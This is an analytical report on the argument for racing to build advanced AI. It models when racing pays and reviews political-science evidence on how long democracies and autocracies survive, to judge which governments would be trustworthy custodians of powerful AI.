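# Can we forecast which governments will be trustworthy custodians of advanced AI?

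## What the race argument assumes about future governments

Supporters of the race argument in AI policy believe that one country, nearly always the United States, should build the most powerful AI systems before its rivals do. They argue that whoever builds them first may be able to dominate everyone else, and that the world would be safer if that country led. The argument has reached the U.S. government. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most capable humans in every kind of cognitive work. A year later the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan.

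The argument for racing to build advanced AI includes a prediction about governments, though much of the dispute over it concerns how soon the most powerful systems will arrive, how large a lead they give, and whether their makers can control them. In this report, a custodian is a government that controls those systems or can direct them. Someone who prefers an American custodian to a Chinese one is predicting how two governments will behave over the next ten to thirty years, mostly under leaders whom nobody can yet name. People have made such predictions before, and researchers have kept some record of how they turned out.

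### The four premises

The race argument assumes that powerful AI is coming and will give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. It also assumes that a rival is racing for such AI, or soon will be, and that the world is better off if our side holds it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out a similar list of premises in *Against racing to AGI* and then argue against it. In their version, a country should race out of self-interest, because losing would endanger its own security and prosperity. They point out that the claim that a country morally ought to race also requires its victory to be much better for the world as a whole, which is the fourth premise here.

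The evidence on the first premise has moved quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and adds that many people now expect AGI within a decade. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects it sooner, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that one or two more years of the present trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

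Even if timelines are short, the race argument needs a long forecast. People can already observe the government that would be the first custodian, but later governments would inherit the systems. An American president who gained control of them in 2028 would normally hand them to a successor in January 2029, who would hand them on in 2033 or 2037. If the advantage lasts as long as advocates expect, the forecast has to cover all of those governments.

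Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the second premise in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He reasons from the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours, even though Iraq had ample time to dig in. The coalition had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. He expects such a lead to be enough even to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could fire them.

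Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant this premise for the sake of argument but explain how much it requires. The jump in capability has to be extremely rapid, since a gradual one would let other states keep pace through their own projects or attack the leader's project before it succeeded. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts it would, because he thinks countermeasures could hold up even against superintelligence. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that a better model is not enough to build drones, which also takes factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers, and that the country with the best model may not have the most factories. If these doubts are right and nobody gains a decisive advantage, the states that lose the race can still resist the winner and catch up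 with it, so the winner's character matters much less.

Rendall and colleagues find little evidence that China is racing. In public, at least, its government neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's premise in 2024 was that Beijing would mobilise once it recognised the importance of AGI, not that it had already done so. The deeper disagreement is about incentives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which racing is so dangerous to the racer that each side prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it believes the other will. Two governments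 in that position could stop racing if they found a way to check on each other.

### The premise about governments

Advocates often state the fourth premise as if it described two political systems as they are today. Anthropic wrote in a May 2026 policy paper that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Aschenbrenner's case against the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is largely a list of what it has done or is doing: the deaths under Mao Zedong, the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of a free Hong Kong, mass surveillance, and the entrenchment of Xi Jinping as ruler for life. He infers from this record what the party would do with superintelligence. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP," he writes, and he allows that even with such power the party might leave other countries alone, but the history of similar dictatorships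 makes him doubt it.

He offers less evidence about the American side. His preference rests more on institutions than on values. He says he does not know which values are right, so he trusts systems that can correct their own errors. But he also expects superintelligence to tempt whoever holds it to crush opposition, and he thinks anyone would find this hard to resist. He hopes the United States can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers". In effect, he is also forecasting that constitutional limits will hold against a stronger temptation than any they have faced so far, and he gives no probability for this.

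Amodei has since changed his mind about speed, but he still opposes a Chinese lead. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He wants outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then, as far as possible, agreements with authoritarian governments. As Bauschard reads the essay, companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as American firms lead projects associated with the CCP. A Chinese lead, Amodei writes in a passage that Bauschard quotes, "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects the Chinese projects to run risks of misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) that American companies are working to prevent. Even if those projects avoided these risks, he argues, they would be in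 a position to dominate democracies militarily.

The premise about governments was a reason to go fast in Aschenbrenner's essay, but in Amodei's it limits how far the democracies may slow down. That limit makes sense if Chinese custody would be far worse than American custody. If it would be only somewhat worse, a longer slowdown could be worth the risk of losing the lead. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he calls the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated".

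### How much worse would Chinese control be?

The case for a large difference is that liberal democracies are much less likely than dictatorships to use a decisive advantage for conquest or oppression. They might mostly leave other states alone, or spread their own form of government. A dictator with superintelligence could, unlike any earlier dictator, police the population with machines that never disobey, detect disloyalty in each citizen, and end the danger of coups and revolts. The CCP already censors and watches its citizens on a large scale and faces no competitive election, so little at home would restrain it.

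Most of the critics' points concern the American half of the comparison. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system strong enough to give a state dominance abroad would also give the people who control the system unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain. Racing makes this worse because the speed and secrecy it requires shut the public out. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States, and the decline in American democracy during 2025 has made that worry more concrete. They add that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment.

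Amodei shares some of this fear. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he describes a drone army that obeys unlawful orders to which human soldiers would be more likely to object, and surveillance that infers the private details of every citizen's life from data already available. He thinks existing American law is not fully equipped to stop either. He doubts it is safe to entrust such AI wholly to governments or wholly to companies. He argues that the most powerful nations should be democracies, or at least that strong protections against AI-driven repression should exist. By accepting that alternative, he comes close to conceding that the protections matter more than whether a government is called a democracy.

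Some people in China distrust the American side too. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry used that phrase to attack Amodei's September essay, which asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who fears a future in which a few technology companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it openly and cheaply to everyone, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control it. One researcher's blog post is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers think, let alone Chinese leaders. Still, it shows that people on both sides can hold the fourth premise, each with a different side in mind as "our side".

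None of this shows that Chinese custody would be as good as American. The critics' best point is that the gap between the two may be smaller than today's gap between the two political systems. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman describe would do more damage in the United States because it has more checks to lose. Their mechanism is plausible but untested, since no state has yet held such a system, and they do not estimate how likely American checks would be to collapse. The comparison also depends on whose interests are at stake, because a government might respect its own citizens' rights and still bully other countries, or the reverse. A Kenyan or a Brazilian has more reason than an American or a Chinese citizen to care mainly about its conduct abroad.

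### Trustworthy custody in checkable terms

A fair comparison of custodians needs a standard that does not mention either country. Custody is trustworthy if control of the AI stays lawful and accountable to others, if those in control do not use it for mass repression or aggression, and if others can take control away from anyone who abuses it. Outside observers could check each condition.

| Condition | Evidence that a government meets it | Evidence that it fails |
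|---|---|---|
| Lawful | It obeys court rulings against its own use of AI | It ignores such rulings, or removes the judges |
| Answerable | Bodies the leader does not control can inspect how officials use the systems, and can refuse consent | Only the leader's circle knows what the systems do |
| No mass repression or aggression | It neither kills or detains people en masse nor wages wars of conquest | It does any of these, with or without AI |
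| Removable | Leaders who lose an election, or a vote in the ruling body, lose the systems too | Leaders keep the systems after losing office, or use them to stay |

Some of Amodei's proposals could serve as further checks. He wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, and he wants to ban their domestic use. He also wants the government to stop buying bulk personal data from private firms, and anyone facing government action to have the right to use AI as capable as the government's own. We can tell whether a country has such laws without knowing its leaders' intentions. It is harder to tell whether officials follow them, particularly when they use the systems in secret.

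The definition does not require elections, because if "trustworthy" meant "democratic", the claim that democracies make better custodians would be true by definition. A one-party state whose ruling committee could inspect the systems and dismiss its leader would meet part of the standard. The way the conditions on answerability and removal are defined still favours democracies. A reader interested only in how a government will treat people can use the condition on repression and aggression by itself.

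A forecast also needs dates and someone to judge the outcome. "China would be a dangerous custodian" is too vague to score. A forecaster could assign a probability to a more specific claim, such as "This government will meet all four conditions in every year from 2035 to 2045, as judged by a panel chosen in advance", and that claim could turn out to be wrong.

### Three links in the forecast

Such a probability depends on which regime will exist, how it will behave, and whether it will control the AI. A regime here means the rules for choosing, limiting and removing a country's rulers. An election that replaces one party with another changes the government but not the regime.

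Political scientists commonly sort regimes into four types. A liberal democracy holds free and fair elections and has courts, a legislature and rights that effectively limit the executive. An electoral democracy also holds free and fair elections but has weaker limits on the executive. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair. A closed autocracy, such as China, holds no multiparty elections for its chief executive.

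A government's regime type does not determine how it will behave. Democracies have fought aggressive wars, and autocracies differ a good deal in how many of their own people they kill. Even a government that behaves well might not control its AI systems, because a company or a faction in its own security services could direct them in practice. Liu's worry about Anthropic is an example, since it concerns a company and not the American state.

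Research on such questions often uses base rates and hazard rates. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a comparable group of cases. If 10 out of 50 similar democracies broke down within thirty years, the base rate would be 20 percent, though most of the argument would be about which democracies count as similar. A hazard rate is the chance that a regime ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Even at a steady hazard of 2 percent a year, a regime has only a 67 percent chance of lasting twenty years and a 55 percent chance of lasting thirty.

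The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A forecaster who gave an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25.

### When does racing pay?

A small model shows how large the difference between custodians has to be. Suppose that either country A or country B will end up holding the most powerful AI, unless a catastrophe such as a great-power war or the loss of human control comes first. Let pA and pB be the chances that A and B would be trustworthy custodians. Let w be the chance that A leads if it does not race, and dw what racing adds to that chance. Let r be the risk of catastrophe without racing, and dr what racing adds to it. Trustworthy custody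 counts as 1 and every other outcome as 0.

If A does not race, the expected value is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the chance that whoever leads is trustworthy:

(1 − r) × [w × pA + (1 − w) × pB]

If A races, its chance of leading rises to w + dw and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 1 − r − dr:

(1 − r − dr) × [(w + dw) × pA + (1 − w − dw) × pB]

Subtracting the first expression from the second and rearranging, racing pays if

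(1 − r − dr) × dw × (pA − pB) > dr × [w × pA + (1 − w) × pB]

The left side is the gain from shifting custody towards A. The right side is the loss from additional catastrophes, each of which destroys any chance of trustworthy custody.

This example uses w = 0.6, dw = 0.2 and r = dr = 0.05, which are illustrative values that nobody has measured. If A has a 0.9 chance of being trustworthy and B has a 0.2 chance, the left side is 0.126 and the right side is 0.031, so racing is clearly worthwhile. If the chances are 0.5 and 0.4, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.023, so racing is not worthwhile, even though A is still more likely to be trustworthy.

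With the other inputs fixed, whether racing is worthwhile depends only on the ratio of pA to pB. For the figures above, it is worthwhile when pA is more than 1.33 times pB. This threshold varies considerably with the assumptions about racing, as the following values show for w = 0.6 and r = 0.05.

| Added chance of leading (dw) | Added risk of catastrophe (dr) | pA must exceed pB by a factor of |
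|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.91 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.33 |

The low values of dw deserve attention because a rival that sees A racing may race too and cancel most of the gain. With dw still at 0.2, if racing added about 24 percentage points or more to the risk of catastrophe, it would not be worthwhile even if A were certain to be trustworthy and B certain not to be.

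The 0-or-1 scoring gives human extinction the same score as an untrustworthy government. If catastrophe scored −2 instead of 0, racing would no longer be the better choice, even in the favourable case of 0.9 against 0.2. The scoring also treats all untrustworthy custodians as equally bad, which many supporters of racing would reject. If untrustworthy custody scored −0.05 under B and 0 under A, racing would be slightly better than not racing in the close case of 0.5 against 0.4. Finally, the scoring omits partial success, shared control, and a world in which neither country dominates.

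The model also assumes that racing doesn't change pA, which Katzke and Futerman deny. In the favourable case, if racing lowered pA from 0.9 to about 0.77, it would eliminate the whole gain.

The three links can supply the probabilities. Suppose, again only for illustration, that A has a 0.8 chance of still being a democracy when it matters and B has a 0.1 chance of having become one. Suppose also that a democracy has a 0.8 chance of behaving well and an autocracy a 0.2 chance. Then A has a 0.68 chance of behaving well and B a 0.26 chance, a ratio of 2.6. If both governments are equally likely to control their own AI, that third link cancels out of the ratio. If regime type is a weaker guide to conduct, with chances of 0.6 for democracies and 0.4 for autocracies, the two figures become 0.56 and 0.42. The ratio then falls to 1.33, the threshold in the worked example. The conclusion therefore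 depends on how much a regime's type reveals about its conduct and how likely a regime is to survive. Scholars have studied both for decades, and survival is easier to count.

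## How long democracies have lasted

Political scientists estimate how long democracies last much as medical researchers estimate how long patients survive. They list every country in every year for which they have data, decide which country-years were democratic, and count how often democracy ended. They call an unbroken run of democratic years a spell. Many spells, including the American one, are still running when the data end. Researchers keep these in the sample because a democracy that has lasted fifty years so far is evidence of durability, even though nobody knows when it will end.

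The simplest hazard rate is the number of failures divided by the number of democratic years. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, counted 39 failures in 1,611 democratic years between 1950 and 1990, or 2.4 percent a year. An average over all democracies is not much use for a forecast about one of them, so most researchers let the hazard vary with a country's traits:

hazard in year t = h0(t) × exp(b1·x1 + b2·x2 + …)

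Here h0(t) is a baseline that can rise or fall as a democracy ages, the x's are traits such as income and growth, and the b's are weights that the researcher fits to past failures. The formula gives a hazard for the United States based on its traits, even if very few countries have shared them.

Estimates of how long democracies last depend a lot on how researchers define a democracy and its end. Przeworski and Limongi require elections that the opposition has some chance of winning, and in doubtful cases they wait until a ruling party has lost one before counting the country as a democracy. They record the regime in place on December 31, so their data omit a collapse if democracy returns within the same year. Other researchers exclude democracies that lasted less than three years. Some datasets count the German occupation of Norway in 1940 as a failure of Norwegian democracy, which is correct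 in a sense but is weak evidence about the strength of Norway's institutions.

### Income

Przeworski and Limongi studied 135 countries, leaving out six that earned at least half their income from oil. They measured income per head in 1985 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. Democracies with incomes below $1,000 failed at a rate of 12.5 percent a year, so their expected lifespan was eight years. Between $1,001 and $2,000 the rate was 5.7 percent, and it kept falling as income rose. Economic decline raised the failure rate. Across all democracies, it was 5.2 percent in years when incomes fell and 1.6 percent in years when they grew.

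Przeworski and Limongi concluded that democracy is "impregnable" in rich countries. The richest democracy to fail was Argentina, which had an income per head of $6,055 in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level and none collapsed, while 39 of the 69 democracies in poorer countries did.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. They drew the line at the income of the richest democracy that failed, so no failure could be above it. Even if the true risk of failure above the line had been 0.4 percent a year, which adds up to 11 percent over thirty years, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in 736 years. Those years also came from only 32 countries, which all went through the same Cold War, so they provide less evidence than 736 independent trials would.

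Przeworski and Limongi suggest that wealth protects democracy by making dictatorship less worth fighting for. People who are already comfortable gain less from seizing everything, and a rich country takes longer to rebuild what the fighting destroys. Other scholars think that the same early modern European history produced both wealth and democracy, and that neither caused the other. Carles Boix argues in *Democracy, Development and the International System* (2011) that development does stabilise democracies. A forecaster can use the correlation either way, but has more reason to expect it to continue if wealth is the cause.

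### Coups and takeovers

Older democracies also seem less likely to break down, though age may protect them only from military coups. In *The hunt for stable democracy*, Svolik (2014) counted 90 breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Of these, 55 were military coups and 27 were incumbent takeovers, in which an elected leader undermined democracy, usually by abolishing or manipulating elections. The other eight resulted from civil wars and popular uprisings.

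In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), the journal article behind this count, Svolik looked for an age at which a democracy's risk of breakdown falls sharply and stays low. He found one for coups, at about two decades, when the annual risk of breakdown drops from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200, but found no such age for takeovers.

This matters for American custody because few people expect American generals to seize the government. The critics of racing mostly fear an elected leader who uses AI to stay in power, and Svolik's evidence suggests that this danger does not decline as a democracy ages. But his data included only 27 takeovers, so he could have missed a decline. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, also separated coups from takeovers, using three measures of democracy. On two of the three, takeovers were less common in countries with longer democratic experience. Higher income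 was associated with fewer coups on two of the three measures, and with fewer takeovers on two of the three.

Treisman adds that takeovers now make up a larger share of breakdowns mainly because coups have become much rarer. The rate of takeovers is not unusual by historical standards.

### One chance in 3,000

Treisman, who teaches at the University of California, Los Angeles, also estimated the risk to American democracy in a 2018 article on the political science site Good Authority. He put the chance that it would break down in a given year at less than 1 in 3,000 as of 2016. He used data from Polity, a project that scores countries from −10 to 10 and counts those at 6 or above as democracies. His predictors were income, growth, political history and how democratic a country's neighbours were. By the same model, breakdown was 78 times as likely in Weimar Germany in 1932, just before Hitler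 took power, as in the United States in 2016, and 203 times as likely in Chile in 1972, the year before Augusto Pinochet's coup.

Those multiples make the United States look very safe. They also imply that the model gave German democracy less than a 3 percent chance of failing in the coming year, and Chilean democracy less than 7 percent. These failures don't make the model wrong, since rare events happen, but it used no data on the Nazi vote or the mood of the Chilean army. It estimates how fragile countries with similar economies and histories tend to be, so it cannot distinguish a quiet American year from one in which a president tries to overturn an election.

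The 2021 paper describes a fuller version of the model. With Polity data it covers 3,656 country-years, reaching back to the nineteenth century. The baseline hazard follows a Weibull distribution, a standard curve that lets risk rise or fall steadily with age. The predictors are:

- income per head and its growth rate
- how long the country has been democratic, and how many times its democracy has failed before
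- its current democracy score, and the average score of its neighbours
- whether it has a presidential system
- whether the year falls after the Cold War, and whether democracies worldwide have been growing faster than autocracies

In the Polity version, doubling a country's income cuts the hazard of breakdown by about a third, and each extra percentage point of growth cuts it by 8 percent. A past breakdown roughly quadruples it. Having a presidential system makes no clear difference. Treisman also added oil income, state capacity and inequality for the smaller set of countries with data, and found no sign that inequality led to breakdown.

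He then ran the model on three other measures of democracy. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates countries as free, partly free or not free. V-Dem, a project based in Sweden, relies largely on expert ratings, and the Lexical Index records whether a country holds competitive elections with universal suffrage. The last column below assumes that each hazard stays constant for thirty years.

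| What counts as failure | US hazard per year | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falling below the Lexical Index threshold | 0.00002% | 0.0006% |
| Falling below 6 on Polity | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| No longer a democracy for V-Dem | 0.07% | 2.1% |
| No longer "free" for Freedom House | 0.6% | 17% |

The Freedom House figure is the highest partly because its test is easier to fail. About a third of the country-years it rates "partly free" still count as democratic on Polity's scale. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, and they shift between versions. The 2021 paper puts the risk in Germany in 1932 at 115 times the American risk in 2018, and the risk in Chile in 1972 at 234 times. He thinks the rough size of the gap matters more than the exact figures. By his calculation, the American economy would have to shrink by about 62 percent in a year to raise the US risk to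 Chile's.

The model does well on average. Treisman fitted a simple version using only income and state capacity to data up to 1999, then used it to predict the number of failures from 2000 to 2018. It correctly predicted 22 for Polity and came close for the Lexical Index (30 predicted, 31 actual) and Freedom House (24 predicted, 22 actual). It was far off only for V-Dem (19 predicted, 40 actual).

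But we can learn little about the United States from this success. In the Polity data, 73 percent of breakdowns happened in countries that had been democratic for less than twenty years and had incomes below $10,000. Foreign occupations aside, Treisman found no failure above an income of about $26,000 or after more than 52 years of democracy. In 2018 the United States had an income of $55,000 and, by Polity's dates, had been a democracy for 218 years. Its tiny estimated risk comes from extending a curve well past the last failure, and a different curve could fit the known failures about as well and put the risk several times higher. Treisman also raised his figure for the highest income at which a democracy had failed, from $22,000 in 2018 to $26,000 by 2021, because both Freedom House and V-Dem had downgraded Hungary.

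In 2020 Polity's coders lowered the US score to 5, so by the measure used for the estimate of 1 in 3,000, American democracy broke down four years later. Treisman makes a good case that the coders departed from their own rules, though he allows that a very rare event may have happened. Either way, the chance that Polity would record an American breakdown was evidently much higher than the model implied. The published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), still concludes that the risk is extremely low.

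### Does wealth still protect democracy?

Brownlee and Miao's *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from 5,563 country-years and 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019. It estimates that an average electoral democracy of the early twenty-first century has slightly better than a one-in-three chance of surviving twenty years if its income per head, excluding oil, is $1,000 at 2017 prices. The chance rises to 60 percent at $5,000, 75 percent at $10,000 and 97 percent at $20,000. A 97 percent chance of surviving twenty years corresponds to a risk of breakdown of about 0.15 percent a year, or 4.5 percent over thirty years.

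Brownlee and Miao also find that two changes in risk have roughly offset each other since 2000. The annual risk of a coup has fallen by 0.9 percentage points, while the annual risk of a takeover has risen by 0.6. They treat Turkey as the main exception, because President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan ended electoral democracy there when the country's income was 70 percent above Argentina's 1975 level. They note that 73 percent of breakdowns from 2000 to 2019 happened in countries with less than half of Argentina's 1975 income.

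Brownlee and Miao define backsliding as a fall of at least 0.1 in V-Dem's electoral democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1. They found thirty cases between 2000 and 2019, only eight of which ended in democratic breakdown. Another twenty democracies broke down without backsliding first. Brownlee and Miao therefore see backsliding as something most democracies recover from.

Yascha Mounk, in *The Danger Is Real* (2022), objects that it was too early to count Hungary and the United States among the survivors. This is a fair complaint about any study that ends in 2019, since a country still declining then had not yet recovered or failed. Tom Ginsburg, in *The Value of Tyrannophobia*, accepts that wealth protects democracies from outright collapse, but thinks erosion is the main concern and that the United States could suffer a lot more of it.

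The evidence that wealth prevents erosion is much weaker. Dean (2024) reports on a study led by Cornell political scientists that found episodes of democratic decline in nearly forty countries since 1990. Half of these countries were above the income at which earlier scholars had thought democracy safe, and so were most of the severe cases. This undermines the idea of a safe income, but it does not show that rich and poor democracies run equal risks. To compare the risks, we would also need to know how many rich democracies did not decline.

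*Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) does make that comparison, for 92 countries from 1995 to 2020. Rau and Stokes count a democracy as eroding when an elected leader weakens both the checks from courts and the legislature and those from voters, the press and civil society. They found 23 such episodes, lasting nine years on average. The best predictor was income inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient. In any given year, the chance of being in an episode is 4 percent for a country as equal as Sweden, 8.4 percent for one as unequal as the United States, and 31 percent for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. Political polarisation also raises the risk.

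In Rau and Stokes's model, income had a weak effect on erosion that disappeared in some versions, and the age of a democracy had no effect. The result for age fits Svolik's finding about takeovers. The result for income may be partly due to how Rau and Stokes chose their countries. Except for Venezuela, they included only countries that stayed democratic throughout the period, which left out many of the poor democracies that collapsed. When they compared each country only with itself at other times, higher income was associated with less erosion.

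The 8.4 percent is the chance that erosion is under way in a given year, not a yearly risk of breakdown, so it would be wrong to compound it. If episodes last nine years, a country that spends 8.4 percent of its time in one has roughly a 1 percent chance of entering a new one each year. This conversion is crude, but it lets us compare the figure with the others. The result is about thirty times Treisman's 2018 estimate, though for a milder event.

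Researchers who think democracies are resilient accept much of this. Brownlee, interviewed in Democracy Paradox's *Jason Brownlee Believes We Underestimate Democratic Resilience*, compares backsliding to a business cycle, with declines and recoveries that are largely separate from whether a dictator takes over. In a 2023 talk summarised in Stanford University's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, Treisman said that American breakdown was very unlikely but that erosion was still quite plausible. The two camps are mostly predicting different events, breakdown and erosion, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. They do disagree about inequality. Treisman found that it did not predict breakdown, whether measured before or after taxes, while Rau and Stokes found that it predicts erosion on every measure they tried. Both could be right if inequality helps ambitious leaders win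 office but seldom enables them to end democracy.

Trustworthy custody can fail through either erosion or breakdown. A president who purges judges and shuts the legislature out of decisions about AI has already failed the conditions on lawfulness and answerability, even if the next election is free. For those conditions, the risk of erosion is the better guide. Breakdown matters most for the condition on removal, because that is when voters can no longer take the systems away from a leader. All of these studies end by 2020, before the American decline of 2025.

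### From one year to thirty

If the hazard is h in every year, the chance of at least one breakdown in T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T

The table applies this to four hazards, each close to an estimate from the research above.

| Hazard per year | Similar to | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | Treisman's US estimate for 2016 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 0.5% | Svolik's figure for democracies over about twenty years old | 5% | 10% | 14% |
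| 1% | Start of erosion in a country as unequal as the US | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 2% | Slightly below the average democracy, 1950 to 1990 | 18% | 33% | 45% |

Extending the forecast from ten years to thirty at most triples the risk, while moving from the top row of the table to the bottom multiplies the thirty-year risk by about 45. A forecaster who wants a better estimate should therefore spend more time on which countries resemble the United States, and on what counts as failure, than on whether powerful AI will arrive in 2030 or 2045.

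Doubt about the model also raises the forecast risk. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident in the 1-in-3,000 annual hazard but sees a 10 percent chance that the United States is like an average democracy, with an annual hazard of 2 percent. Their thirty-year risk should be about 5.4 percent, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the 2 percent hazard, which they think is probably wrong. To justify an overall forecast of 1 percent, they would have to be almost certain of Treisman's extrapolation. The previous section's illustration gave country A a 0.8 chance of still being a democracy when it mattered, which corresponds to a constant annual hazard of about 0.7 percent over thirty years. That is far above Treisman's estimate and somewhat above Svolik's figure for older democracies.

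The formula assumes a constant hazard, but a crisis can raise the hazard for several years, and it may fall once a democracy has survived its first decades. The formula also counts only first failures, and some countries later return to democracy.

### Losing democracy and getting it back

Greece, Chile and Uruguay all lost their democracies and later recovered them. A country can therefore be a democracy in year 30 without having been one throughout. Przeworski and Limongi describe this with a model in which a country is always in one of two states. A democracy fails with probability h each year, and an autocracy becomes a democracy with probability r. In the long run the country is democratic for a share of the time equal to

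s = r / (h + r)

In their data for countries with incomes above $5,000, democracies failed at 0.23 percent a year and dictatorships gave way to democracy at 5.7 percent, so s is 96 percent. For a country that starts as a democracy, the chance of being one in year T is

s + (1 − s) × (1 − h − r)^T

| Hazard (h) | Recovery rate (r) | Democratic in all 30 years | Democratic in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
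| 1% | 5.7% | 74% | 87% |
| 1% | 1% | 74% | 77% |
| 2% | 5.7% | 55% | 76% |
| 2% | 1% | 55% | 60% |

With the faster recovery rate, a country is about half as likely to be an autocracy in year 30 as to have been one at some point by then. But that rate is close to a guess for a country as rich as the United States is now, because it is based on eight transitions in 140 years of dictatorship, and only one of them happened at an income above $7,000.

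For custody of advanced AI, the chance of unbroken democracy is usually the right figure to use. Even at a recovery rate of 5.7 percent, an autocracy lasts between seventeen and eighteen years on average, which is long enough to misuse the systems. In past recoveries, the rulers also had no such systems to protect them. If a ruler could use AI to make himself impossible to remove, r would fall to zero after the first breakdown, and the last two columns of the table would be identical.

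## How long autocracies have lasted and what replaced them

When a dictator loses power, someone from his own circle may replace him, a rival group may set up a new dictatorship, or the country may become a democracy. The two-state model above counts only the last of these as a change. A forecast about a Chinese custodian needs to cover all three outcomes, because a new dictatorship would also inherit the AI systems.

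*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) lists all 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the written or unwritten rules that determine which group leaders come from and whether that group can restrain them. Iran has been an autocracy throughout its independent history, but it has had two regimes, a monarchy until 1979 and clerical rule since. A regime ends when an opponent wins an election and takes office, force brings a different group to power, or the rulers change the rules so much that leaders come from a different group.

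This definition makes dictatorships look much less durable. The median regime in the data lasted 14 years, while the median stretch of unbroken autocracy, which ends only when a country crosses Polity's threshold for democracy, lasted 28.

Geddes and colleagues sort most autocracies into four types, according to who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces:

- In a party regime, a ruling party controls them and can at times restrain the leader.
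- In a military regime, a group of officers does, and the officers can restrain one another.
- In a personalist regime, one man decides, whether or not he wears a uniform. Idi Amin of Uganda was a general, but he shut most of the army out of decisions, so his regime counts as personalist.
- In a monarchy, a royal family is in control.

An analysis on Good Authority found that 3 percent of party regimes failed each year, compared with 6 percent of personalist regimes and 12 percent of military regimes. Military officers often prefer to hand power to civilians because governing threatens the unity and reputation of the armed forces. Geddes and colleagues report an annual failure rate of about 2 percent for monarchies.

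If a party regime has a constant 3 percent chance of ending each year, its chance of surviving ten years is 0.97^10, or 74 percent. Its chance of surviving twenty years is 54 percent, and thirty years 40 percent. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Type of regime | Failure rate per year | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | 2% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
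| Party | 3% | 74% | 54% | 40% |
| Personalist | 6% | 54% | 29% | 16% |
| Military | 12% | 28% | 8% | 2% |

China belongs in the party row, at least as a starting point, but that row mixes very different cases. Some ruling parties, such as Ghana's in 1966, collapsed at the first serious challenge, while Mexico's governed for most of the twentieth century. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are both building large AI data centres, belong in the first row, whose rate is based on only nineteen monarchies.

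### What comes after a breakdown

Between 1946 and 2010, more than half of the autocracies that broke down were replaced by another autocracy. Only military regimes gave way to democracy more often than not. Democracy became a more likely outcome after the Cold War. From 1990 to 2010, democracies replaced about two in three of the party regimes that broke down and about half of the personalist ones. Of the eight countries where an autocratic monarchy ended, only Nepal became a democracy.

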